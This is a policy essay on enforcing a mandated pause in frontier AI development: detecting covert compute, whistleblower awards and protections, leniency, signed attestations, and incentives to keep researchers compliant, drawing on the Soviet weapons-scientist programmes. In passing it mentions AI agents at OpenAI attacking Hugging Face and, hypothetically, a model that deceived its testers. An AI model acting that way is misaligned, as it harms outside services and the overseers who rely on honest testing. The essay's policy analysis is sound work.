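Scher and colleagues would look for chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, power consumption, inspections and intelligence. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies make them. Chips already sold are harder to find, and some have entered the black market. Smugglers may have taken 140,000 chips into China in 2024, and 1% of those would be enough to equip 175 groups with eight each. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight chips.

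Larger operations should be easier to find. A violator might try to avoid a conspicuous data centre by spreading a training run over many smaller sites, but *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that such a run would be highly unlikely to stay secret if a combination of detection methods were used. MIRI also published the draft agreement and wants to show that such an agreement can work. In addition, the paper's conclusion concerns training operations, which take far more computing than many experiments.

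Overlapping detection methods help less against a hidden site. Suppose each of Baker and colleagues' six methods has an independent 30% chance of exposing a project, which gives them an 88% chance together. If the chips are missing from official records, the three technical methods can't help, and the chance falls to 66%. If AI agents also do nearly all the work for one or two loyal owners, whistleblowers and interviews may be useless too, leaving only the 30% chance that an intelligence agency finds the project. The fine needed to deter a $20 billion violation rises from about $23 billion at an 88% chance of detection to $67 billion at 30%, and no fine will deter an owner that is a government.

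### Privacy, trade secrets and political abuse

Scher warns that bad actors could use these powers for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could design them badly. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would create some openings for authoritarianism, but think the present course carries more risk.

The privacy objection is weakest for large data centres, which are industrial sites with few people in them. Monitoring software on researchers' work computers, another of Scher's methods, is more intrusive, but banks and defence contractors already use similar tools. The strictest version would require researchers to work in secure rooms without their phones. Some, including safety researchers, would presumably leave the field rather than accept that.

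Baker and colleagues want to limit monitoring to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. That would spare ordinary businesses, universities and hobbyists, but it would probably miss nearly all research of the kind in Barnett's sample. Even ZeRO needed far less hardware than that. Monitoring every group of eight chips would mean watching a great many innocent people, and the government would probably still miss some violators. It seems better to accept that gap, investigate small groups only when there is evidence against them, and concentrate routine monitoring on the large clusters where small groups' ideas would become dangerous.

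Firms would worry more about trade secrets. An auditor who moved between companies would learn the best methods of each, and a leak could erase much of a developer's lead. It could also weaken the pause by spreading the methods the law was trying to contain. Automated review reduces this risk if it reports only possible violations and a human looks at the code only when necessary.

A cryptographic ledger could let a firm keep its code private until inspectors had a reason to see it. Each time the code changed, the firm would record a short digital fingerprint of it that revealed nothing about the contents. If inspectors later demanded the code, they could calculate its fingerprint and compare it with the recorded one. A doctored copy wouldn't match. But the ledger couldn't prove that the firm had recorded all its code, so inspectors would still have to check that the recorded programs accounted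 for the work the firm's chips had done.

Political abuse is harder to prevent with technology. A president could send inspectors to a company that had criticised him, or use their findings to help a rival he favoured. The danger is greatest when the same equipment can monitor chips and switch them off, because whoever controls it could shut down a lawful business. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Under an international agreement, the parties could be different governments, while a national law could require a court order.

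Such approvals take time, and a firm could finish the model before a month-long dispute ended. A law could let officials halt a suspicious run immediately but require a judge to review the order within, say, 72 hours. It could also make the government compensate the firm if the suspicion proved wrong.

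## Who would report a violation, and what would persuade them to?

A covert project can keep its chips out of official records, but its staff will still know about the work. Their knowledge matters most when the work leaves few physical traces. For example, if inspectors learn of an experiment on eight chips, it will probably be from someone who was there.

Insiders also learn about wrongdoing without having to look for it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who first exposed each one. Employees exposed 17% of them, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, only 7%. A covert AI project publishes no accounts for auditors or journalists to study, so its own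 staff would pose an even greater risk of exposure.

### How long a group can keep a secret

Suppose that everyone who knows about a covert project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, and that each person decides independently. The chance that at least one of n people reports it that year is 1 − 0.98^n, which is about 87% for 100 people and 18% for 10. If AI agents allowed 60 people to do the work of 100, the chance would fall from 87% to 70%. A project with 10 people that runs for ten years has the same 87% chance of being reported as one with 100 people that runs for a year.

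Smaller groups require a much larger penalty to deter. If violators were punished whenever someone reported them, and only then, deterring the $20 billion violation discussed earlier would take a fine of about $23 billion for a project of 100 people and $109 billion for a project of 10.

The assumption that people decide independently whether to report may well be wrong. Suppose half of all covert projects recruit only people who would never report, while members of the other half each have a 4% chance of reporting within a year. The average chance per person is still 2%, but the chance that someone reports a project of 100 people that year falls from 87% to 49%. For a project of 10, it hardly changes. Colleagues also influence each other. If one person complains and loses her job, the others may decide to keep quiet.

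The 2% is only an illustration, and the true figure could be lower. No foreign scientist who knew something about He Jiankui's plans is known to have told the Chinese authorities, and it took outside researchers to expose Volkswagen's fraud.

### Does money persuade people?

Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. These rewards are more likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% of those in other industries, and the difference remained after they controlled for other industry features. The successful False Claims Act whistleblowers in their sample received $46.7 million on average.

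They found no sign that job protection had a similar effect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report fraud at listed companies. But the study covered only about the first two years of the law, when officials were interpreting it narrowly. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Stronger protection might have worked better.

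A later study, *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), provides better evidence of cause and effect. It uses three appeals court decisions that made False Claims Act cases more rewarding in only some parts of the United States. Courts in the affected areas received 6.9% more whistleblower lawsuits. The Justice Department also spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case there, and more cases ended in a settlement, which suggests that the extra lawsuits were not mainly meritless.

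The two studies imply very different benefits from offering awards during a pause. If awards made each insider 6.9% more likely to report, the chance of exposing a 10-person project within a year would rise only from 18% to 19%, but it would rise to 46% if awards tripled each insider's chance of reporting. The court decisions only made existing awards more generous, so introducing awards where there were none could have a larger effect. But both studies are about fraud, and AI researchers might respond differently to awards.

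AI researchers also have more income to lose. Dyck and colleagues report that 82% of named employee whistleblowers said they had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties, but Dey and colleagues point out that this figure comes from only 17 people. In their own, much larger sample, firms fired the whistleblower in more than a third of cases and did not retaliate in 21%. In the long term, whistleblowers' incomes were about 8.6% ($6,500 a year) lower. They could expect a reward of around $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of that loss. For an OpenAI employee with $1.5 million a year in stock awards, 8.6% of the stock alone is $129,000 a year, so the same reward would cover about 13 months.

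The SEC runs the best-known program for larger awards. Since 2010 it has paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions of more than $1 million, and they can report anonymously. According to the National Law Review, it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people by the end of its 2024 fiscal year, or about $5 million each. But annual awards fell from $600 million in 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. The 2025 total went to 48 people, so the average award was about $1.25 million, less than one year's stock pay at OpenAI.

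Basing awards on a percentage of the fine may also be a mistake under a pause. At the SEC's rates, a $67 billion fine would produce an award of between $6.7 billion and $20 billion, far more than anyone would need. A percentage could also tempt an insider to wait for the violation to grow, because the fine would grow with it. The SEC reduced eight awards in 2025 for unreasonable delay, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A three-week training run would be over before an insider who waited a month reported it. An award that started at a fixed amount and shrank every week would give insiders a reason to report early.

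### Awards when there is no fine to share

One whistleblower in the SEC report explained complicated transactions to investigators, identified key witnesses and documents, and saved them a lot of time. The whistleblower received nothing, because the agency had not collected any money when it made its decision. The same could happen to someone who reported an AI start-up with no assets, or a firm that the government dissolved before it paid its fine.

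The SEC already pays whistleblowers from a separate fund, which held about $319 million at the end of fiscal year 2025. The money comes from sanctions on violators in general, but this doesn't solve the problem, because each award is still a percentage of what the agency collects in that whistleblower's case.

A pause law could set the award in advance, at perhaps $20 million for exposing a prohibited training run and less for exposing a small experiment. Developers could pay into the award fund as a condition of the charters that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require. Ten awards of $20 million a year would cost $200 million, about 0.4% of OpenAI's annual revenue. The government could add to the fund by selling confiscated chips for permitted uses. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s would be worth about $310 million, though used chips would fetch less. Eight H100s from a small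 project would be worth only $250,000, so the fund would need other money to reward people who exposed such projects.

### Turning partners into witnesses

The people who know most about a violation are usually taking part in it, and they could go to prison if they confess. A leniency policy encourages them to come forward by reducing or waiving punishment for the first participant who confesses and gives evidence.

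Competition authorities use leniency against cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to fix prices. In 1993 the US Justice Department began promising automatic immunity to the first cartel member that confessed before an investigation started, and to employees who cooperated. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), the economist Nathan Miller examined 20 years of cartel prosecutions and found that discoveries of cartels rose soon after the change, then fell below their earlier level. One would expect this if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. But nobody can count the cartels that stayed hidden, so the later fall could have other causes.

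Suppose an AI executive and a data centre owner run a covert project together. For each, success is worth as much as avoiding three years in prison, and a conviction would mean ten years. If both keep quiet, each has a 10% chance of conviction, or an average of one year in prison, so silence is worth 3 − 1 = 2 years to each. Without leniency, neither would confess, because confessing would mean prison.

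Now suppose that the first to confess goes free and the other gets the full ten years. Confessing is worth 0 to the executive, and silence is worth 2(1 − r) − 10r, where r is the probability she gives to her partner confessing. Silence is better only if r is below one in six, or about 17%. If she had ten partners, each with a 2% chance of confessing, the chance of at least one confession would be 18%, and she would do better to confess first.

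An investigation makes the partnership even less stable. If it raises the chance of conviction from 10% to 30%, silence is worth 3 − 3 = 0 even with a reliable partner, so any doubt about the partner makes confessing better. Officials could therefore get confessions by announcing an investigation before they have enough evidence to prosecute. The violators need to trust each other to keep breaking the pause, just as firms in the assurance game described earlier needed to trust each other to comply with it.

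Leniency could also encourage some people to join a project, since they could confess if it went badly. To discourage this, the law could require anyone who confessed to give up their profits and hand over any models, and it could deny immunity to whoever organised the project. Whistleblower awards raise a similar problem. The SEC can give awards to some people who took part in a violation, but it reduced four awards in 2025 because the whistleblower had participated in the misconduct or profited from it. A pause law could also reduce awards for such people, and reserve the full award for those who knew about the project but hadn't joined it.

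Leniency from one government does little for someone working on another government's covert project. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and having national leaders declare publicly that taking part in restricted research is a serious offence even when a superior orders it. As a precedent, he cites the CIA director's 1973 order that all employees report activities outside the agency's charter.

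### The law for AI staff today

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. A pause would bring more of it under these laws by making restricted research a crime. California, for example, already has a general law that protects employees who report violations of state or federal law to the authorities.

SB 53, California's AI disclosure law, adds some protection for people who report dangers. It covers a report only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). A researcher who saw a modest but forbidden experiment might not be able to show it was that dangerous, and would then have to rely on the general law.

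In the European Union, a 2019 directive requires member states to protect whistleblowers, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Dey and colleagues note that the directive doesn't require financial rewards and that it encourages people to tell their employer first. Telling the employer first is reasonable for an oversight, but it would give managers running a covert project time to hide the evidence. The AI Act's research exemption could also leave someone unsure whether there was a breach to report.

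The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI companies. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) with support from both parties, and it went to a Senate committee. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By late August, the protections had not become law, and Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve them. Like the superintelligence bill, Grassley's original bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it.

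Grassley's bill would suit a pause fairly well, because it protects people who report any violation of federal law in the development of AI. An employee would only have to reasonably believe she was right. If her employer retaliated, she would only have to show that her report had contributed to its decision, and she could get her job back with double back pay. But the bill offers no awards, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

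Gitau and colleagues support the bill but identify two gaps in it that would matter especially under a pause. The bill doesn't protect an employee who refuses an order to break the law, so a firm could dismiss a researcher for declining to do restricted research. It also leaves out outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, who may see a developer's unreleased models without being its employees or contractors. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill's protections to anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

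Some AI staff could already get a whistleblower award from the SEC. If Anthropic, which is now a listed company, hid a prohibited training run from its shareholders, an employee could report it as securities fraud and claim a share of any monetary sanctions. This wouldn't help much with a project that had a single owner, and so no investors to deceive.

### Shares, visas and confidentiality agreements

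In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on its exit agreements. Sayidali and colleagues explain that employees of a private company often can't sell their shares until it organises a sale, which gives the company power over them even after they leave. Anthropic's stock market listing should weaken this power, but OpenAI is still private.

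Courts disagree about whether a whistleblower can recover shares she would have received later. Gitau and colleagues want Grassley's bill to state that back pay includes equity. They also propose fining firms up to 1% of worldwide revenue for retaliation, which would be about $500 million for OpenAI.

Employees who own shares in their firm could have a strong financial reason to keep quiet, even if the firm never retaliated. The researcher in the earlier example, who has $6 million in OpenAI shares, could lose all of it if her report led the government to dissolve the company. With a 30% chance of receiving a $20 million award, her expected gain would also be $6 million, so she would only break even before counting the damage to her career. Threatening a firm with dissolution may therefore make its employees less willing to report it. The fund could solve this by compensating successful whistleblowers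 for their lost shares as well as paying them an award.

A researcher on a work visa could lose her right to stay in the country along with her job. Grassley's bill doesn't address this. Gitau and colleagues propose letting a whistleblower keep working in the United States for up to two years if retaliation puts her visa at risk, with extensions while her complaint is pending. The protection would have to begin when she filed the complaint, because an H-1B holder's 60-day grace period after losing her job would run out long before anyone ruled on it.

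Confidentiality agreements can discourage people from reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees may not know they are unenforceable. Grassley's bill would stop a firm from enforcing such an agreement against someone who had made a protected report, but it wouldn't stop the firm from asking its staff to sign one. An SEC rule goes further and makes it illegal to impede reporting to the agency, even if nobody was silenced. Sayidali and colleagues report that one company paid an $18 million penalty under this rule, and they want a similar rule for AI.

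### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company is punishing people for raising concerns. The company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

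The researchers rejected this account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers also feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

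Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the company's policies allowed. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, and a safety researcher can break a confidentiality rule like anyone else. But colleagues who don't know the details may conclude that speaking to an outside evaluator is risky. Grassley's bill might not have helped, because it protects reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress, and METR is none of these. A pause law could avoid such disputes by naming the outside bodies that staff may speak to and what staff may tell them.

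### False and malicious reports

Large awards and easy reporting would also attract bad information. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in its 2025 fiscal year, and two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. The SEC can permanently ban people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, and it banned five that year. The False Claims Act discourages weak claims by making the whistleblower bring a lawsuit, which takes time and money, but that could also deter an honest researcher who had just lost her job.

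Malicious reports could do more damage under a pause than in most industries, because in such a close race a false accusation that shut down a rival's data centre for three weeks could be quite valuable. Employees might also exaggerate out of a grudge, or honestly mistake permitted research for forbidden work. Officials could limit the harm by comparing each report with the firm's declared computing before ordering a halt, unless the report described an immediate danger. The law could punish people who knowingly lied and protect those who had reasonable grounds but were wrong.

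A whistleblower's report, like an audit, could leak trade secrets, because the whistleblower may need to describe a new training method to show that it is illegal. Gitau and colleagues want to protect people who go public after official channels fail, or when the danger is serious and imminent. Under a pause, it would make sense to protect someone who revealed that a project existed but not someone who published its algorithms.

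### Signed statements from several employees

Whistleblowing depends on someone choosing to come forward. Officials could instead require people to state regularly whether they know of a violation. Scher proposes that declared organisations submit signed statements from at least five employees in different divisions, attesting that no restricted research is under way or planned. He models this on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their company's financial reports and sets criminal penalties for false statements.

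An attestation would make it harder for a manager to claim later that she hadn't known about a project. She would have a reason to ask what her colleagues were doing before she signed, and if she refused to sign, inspectors would have a reason to investigate. Attestations would also be cheap, though Scher thinks they would be ineffective against a highly competent violator.

Whether signed statements exposed a violation would depend largely on who signed them. Suppose ten people at a company of 4,000 know about a covert project. If inspectors chose five employees at random, the chance of including any of the ten would be only about 1%, and employees who didn't know about the project could sign a false statement believing it was true. If all ten were among the 50 people who controlled the company's chips and research budgets, and inspectors chose five of those 50, the chance would be 69%.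 Anyone chosen who knew about the project would have to refuse to sign, confess or commit a crime by lying. The firm shouldn't choose the signatories, because it could pick people who knew nothing.

Threatening to punish false statements could backfire if someone signed honestly and discovered the project a week later. She might help hide it for fear that nobody would believe she hadn't known. The law could give her a short period, perhaps 14 days from the discovery, to correct her statement without penalty and claim an award.

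## What would make complying less costly?

A researcher who obeys a pause may lose money, interesting work and her place in the field, and a firm may lose the growth its investors paid for. A government can reduce these losses as well as punish those who break the pause. Rewards may also work where detection is weak. Inspectors would probably never find a researcher testing ideas on eight chips, but she might stop if she had a better job available.

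### Pay, leave and a job to go to

Most of the proposals for staff come from *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* and its readers. These proposals were meant for a voluntary pause, but most would also suit a legally mandated one.

One reader's "extremely major" suggestion is to pay staff mainly in cash, which would keep its value if the company stopped frontier work. Take an employee who earns $500,000 in cash and $1.5 million in shares each year. If a pause cuts the share price by 40%, she loses $600,000 of that year's pay. With $1.5 million in cash and $500,000 in shares, she would lose $200,000. She would also risk less by reporting a violation, because less of her wealth would depend on her employer's survival. This would be expensive, because a company can issue shares without spending cash. Replacing $1.5 million in stock with cash for each of about 4,000 employees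 would cost OpenAI, which is already losing money, $6 billion a year.

Paying staff in cash from now on wouldn't protect them from losses on shares they already own, so another reader suggests buying those shares back. A buyback after the pause begins would lock in the employees' losses unless the company paid the pre-pause price. The company could promise that price in advance, in effect insuring its staff against a pause. If 4,000 people each held $6 million in shares, keeping the promise would cost $24 billion, nearly half of OpenAI's annual revenue, at a time when investors might not want to lend. Covering only the 500 people with the most valuable skills would cost $3 billion, but the other 3,500 might resent being left out.

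The essay also proposes giving staff notice, perhaps through an internal prediction market where they bet on whether a pause will begin within a certain time. People who have had a year to plan are less likely to revolt. But a firm with a year's notice could rush to finish its largest training run. Legislatures debate bills in public, so a mandatory pause would come with some warning anyway.

Paid leave, possibly for several years, would protect researchers' income and give them less reason to join a rival. It would do little to deter those who might break the pause out of curiosity or fear of getting out of practice. An expert with a full salary, no work to do and a few chips at home would resemble the kind of violator that inspectors would find hardest to catch.

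A better idea for such people is a "pause role", a project that each employee would know in advance they were going to join. The reader who proposed it admits that planning would be hard because the right work depends on what caused the pause. A firm whose model weights had been stolen would need security engineers, while one whose model had deceived its testers would need people to study deception. Another reader suggests letting safety work grow to half of a company's resources or more as the danger increases, so that everyone else could join existing teams. Anthropic has started to do something similar. A comment on StanislavKrym's post about the six-week delay says the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work.

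Researchers who don't want to work on safety could build narrow AI. The draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues would permit and encourage specialised work in fields such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. This might satisfy someone who went into AI to cure diseases, but probably not someone who wants to build the most capable general model.

The draft would also require each country to set up a secure system for reporting accidental restricted discoveries. Officials could use it to record who discovered what and when, then publish the names after the pause. Breit's committee planned something similar for the fission papers in 1940. Such a record would give researchers who want credit a reason to report an idea without taking it further.

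### Limits on joining another developer

A company might pay for all this and still lose its researchers to a rival. Some employers use non-compete agreements, which bar staff from working for a competitor for a time after they leave. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, enforces almost none of them. Britain allows reasonable ones, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some staff there to non-competes of up to a year while continuing to pay them.

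Non-competes would add little to a mandatory pause, because the pause would bind domestic rivals too. They could also keep a researcher from joining another company's safety team, hold down her pay, and make her more dependent on an employer she might need to report.

Restrictions on working for foreign developers would be more useful. Scher and colleagues note that American export law already treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export that requires a licence. Since October 2022 the United States has also barred its citizens and residents from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence, and some American engineers soon left their jobs there. A pause law could forbid citizens from doing restricted research for anyone in any country.

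Stopping researchers from emigrating would go much further. International human rights law protects the right to leave a country, with exceptions for national security, and most of the people affected would have done nothing wrong. Even the narrower rule would be hard to enforce against foreign researchers once they went home. It would be better to give them a reason to stay, starting with more than 60 days to find a new job. Congress set a precedent for helping people with dangerous knowledge settle somewhere safer in 1992, when it authorized up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons or other high technology.

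### The Soviet weapons scientists

The closest test of these ideas began after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. An estimated 30,000 to 75,000 senior scientists had worked at its weapons institutes, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Many had their pay cut or lost their work. The National Academies often heard an estimate that a mid-level researcher earned about $100 a month. Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to countries such as Iran, Iraq or North Korea.

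In 1994 the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow began paying weapons scientists to do civilian research, for example on cancer drugs and nuclear safety. The United States, the European Union and Japan provided most of the money. Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax-free and directly into their own bank accounts, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day. According to *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball, 2008), the centre had funded 2,578 proposals involving 69,218 people by the end of 2007, at a cost of $785.2 million. That is about $11,300 per participant.

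Nobody knows how many scientists would have gone to work for hostile states without Western money. The best evidence is a survey of 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes, conducted between November 2002 and January 2003. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) used it to assess the Western programmes. About a fifth of respondents said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The share was 12% among those who had received Western grants and 25% among those who hadn't, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a Wilson Center lecture summary. Russian grants did not reduce willingness, according to a 2005 conference paper of the same title.

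The grants may not explain all of the difference, because they weren't assigned at random. Scientists who won Western grants may already have had better prospects at home and less interest in leaving. The result for Russian grants counts somewhat against this explanation, since scientists had to compete for those too. But Russian grants tended to be small, so a large Russian grant might have worked as well as a Western one.

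The sample also left out some of the people who mattered most, because it excluded closed weapons institutes and the interviewers had to replace 130 scientists who were already working abroad or somewhere distant. The interviewers said they were evaluating Western aid, which gave grant recipients a reason to give reassuring answers. And scientists who said they would consider a job in North Korea might never take one.

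Auditors also found that American money reached only about 6,500 senior scientists in 2000, between 9% and 22% of the estimated total. Three-quarters of them spent four and a half months or less on the funded projects, and the agreements didn't let auditors track what the scientists did for the rest of the year. A similar programme at the US Energy Department often paid the wrong people. Robinson (2008), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, told Congress that 54% of 6,453 participants in a sample of projects claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. About 15% were born in 1970 or later, so they were probably too young to have worked on Soviet weapons.

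Scientists could also pass on what they knew without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe "brain drain through training", in which foreign specialists came to institutes in the former Soviet Union to learn. Russia closed one such programme, for Iranian students in St Petersburg, in 1998. An AI researcher could teach people abroad by video call while being paid for permitted work.

### Would it work for AI researchers?

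AI researchers would cost far more. Paying 500 of them $1.5 million a year each, to replace the average OpenAI stock award, would cost $750 million a year. That is nearly as much as the Moscow centre gave in grants in its first 14 years. Paying the same amount to all of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top companies would cost $7.5 billion a year. A foreign government that needed only 50 people could still outbid the fund.

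But the fund wouldn't have to match every offer, because most AI researchers are not desperate for money. By contrast, state funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, and some scientists struggled to support their families. An AI researcher with several million dollars in savings and a choice of lawful jobs can afford to turn down a covert project.

The threat of punishment also makes it cheaper to reward compliance. Suppose a covert project offers a researcher $2 million more for a year's work than she could earn lawfully. If she has a 10% chance of receiving the five-year sentence discussed earlier, which would cost her about $12.5 million, her expected penalty is $1.25 million. An extra $750,000 for permitted work would therefore be enough to keep her, compared with $2 million if there were no threat of punishment.

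Even a successful programme would leave some people willing to consider restricted research. If grants cut their share from 25% to 12%, a field of 20,000 would still contain 2,400 of them. The 1996 National Academies assessment of the Moscow centre made a similar point, that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, could do a lot of damage.

### What firms could keep

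For a large developer, the most valuable concession would be permission to keep selling its existing models. Under the draft agreement, data centres would stay in private hands and could continue running current AI systems under supervision. OpenAI, for example, would keep its current revenue, which it would risk losing if it broke the pause.

The American bill could remove this incentive if its precursor clause covers models already on sale, because a firm would then lose its main lawful income on the first day. Congress could exempt models released before a certain date but forbid their use for restricted research. Firms would then have to block that use, which might be difficult with models that customers already use to write AI software.

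A pause with the same rules for every firm can benefit some more than others. In the earlier example of a leader and a laggard, the laggard defected because defecting gave it 7 points, compared with 6 if both complied. If a levy on sales of existing models moved 2 points from the leader to the laggard whenever both complied, the laggard would get 8 and choose to comply. The leader would get 11 instead of 13, still more than the 7 it could get by defecting. A statute would have to impose the levy, since a private deal would conflict with antitrust law.

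Equal treatment also means giving no special exemptions to the leader's friends in government. Scher and colleagues would allow lighter physical inspection at sensitive military sites, but worry that different rules could weaken the agreement if people saw them as unfair. A developer that suspected a rival of training models under a defence exemption would be less sure that the rival was complying.

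### Should the state compensate them?

American law probably wouldn't require the government to compensate firms for a temporary pause. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a "taking", for which the Constitution would require payment. A firm could more easily challenge an order to destroy its models. Germany, by contrast, agreed in 2021 to pay nuclear power companies about €2.4 billion for speeding up its exit from nuclear energy, after its constitutional court ruled that they were owed some compensation.

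Full compensation for AI developers would cost far more. Anthropic's spending commitments alone run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Its loss would be much smaller, since it could use many of the chips to serve existing models or rent them out for permitted work. The government could pay only for chips that stood idle because of the pause, and not for the profits firms had hoped to make. It should also exclude chips ordered after the bill appeared, or firms would have a reason to buy more just before the pause.

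Compensation would deter violations better if firms received it at the end of the pause and forfeited it for cheating. This would help most with small firms that can't pay large fines. No fine could deter the start-up in the earlier example from a violation worth more than $150 million, but a fine plus the loss of a $200 million payment could deter violations worth up to $210 million. However, the state would have to pay every start-up that complied, including some that would have complied anyway. Paying 100 start-ups $200 million each would cost $20 billion, so this makes sense only for the few that could do serious damage.

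### Knowing when it will end

A firm can budget for a two-year pause more easily than for one of unknown length. Neither the American bill nor the draft agreement sets an end date that executives could give investors.

Ending the pause when researchers meet conditions they can work towards seems better than ending it on a fixed date. A date would be clearer, but the danger might not have passed by then, and firms would spend the pause preparing to race when it ended. For example, the law could list the tests that a safety method has to pass, require a public review every six months and let developers resume in stages. Firms would then have a commercial reason to put good people on safety research. They would also have a reason to lobby for easy tests, so the people who set the tests should not own shares in the companies.

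Support programmes also need an end. Robinson found that the Energy Department had no exit strategy for its programme, although Russian officials said their scientists no longer needed the help. By 2010, when Russia announced its withdrawal from the Moscow centre, it had come to see the aid as an embarrassing reminder of its past dependence, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* (2011).

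### Rules that people accept

People also obey laws because they think they should. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who considered the authorities legitimate, meaning entitled to be obeyed, broke the law less, even after he accounted for how likely they thought they were to get caught. Their views of legitimacy depended more on whether the police and courts had treated them fairly than on whether they had got what they wanted. Fair treatment meant being able to put their case to someone neutral, honest and polite.

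This matters for a pause because a sense of obligation can restrain a researcher even when nobody is watching. But Tyler relied on people's own reports of minor offences, and in a 2017 review, Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded that researchers had not yet shown that fairer treatment causes people to obey the law more. There is also some evidence from businesses. John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found in *Trust and Compliance* (1994) that Australian nursing homes complied better after inspections in which managers felt the inspectors trusted them. A nursing home has much less to gain from cheating than an AI developer that could gain a $20 billion lead, so fairness is probably more useful with individual researchers than with firms.

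Researchers might also accept the rules more readily if they helped write them. A survey of American life scientists found that they may be more willing to support measures against the misuse of research if scientists develop them, Lab Manager reports. Some respondents had already dropped projects or ended collaborations because they worried about misuse. Only 1,570 of the 10,000 people invited completed the survey, according to the National Academies, and they may have been unusually concerned about the issue. AI researchers could help define restricted research and sit on the panels that hear appeals. But many of them own shares in AI companies, so they shouldn't have the final say.

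### How stigma might work

Scher and colleagues think that making dangerous research socially unacceptable would help a lot, and they would start with publication and funding. A researcher known for restricted work might then find nobody willing to hire her, write papers with her or recommend her students. In 1975, biologists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms.

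Stigma depends on colleagues agreeing that the work is wrong. The Russian scientists largely agreed about weapons. In the survey, 62% said that scientists who did military work abroad harmed Russia, and the same share wanted the government to control who could work abroad. Younger scientists felt less bound by such duties, which is discouraging for a field as young as AI. AI researchers also disagree about whether a pause is necessary. If half of them admired people who defied it, a violator could associate with that half instead.

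Stigma can't affect researchers who break the pause in secret until a colleague finds out, even where most people disapprove. It might also discourage researchers who broke the rules by accident from admitting it. Professional bodies could reduce that risk by treating people who stop and report themselves as members in good standing.

### Rewarding the people who created the danger

Many people would object to giving public money to engineers who had already earned millions by building dangerous systems, but governments have made more objectionable deals. After the Second World War, the United States recruited German rocket engineers through Project Overcast, including some who had worked on rockets that concentration camp prisoners were forced to build. Scher and colleagues cite the project as a precedent for paying experts well to serve the state.

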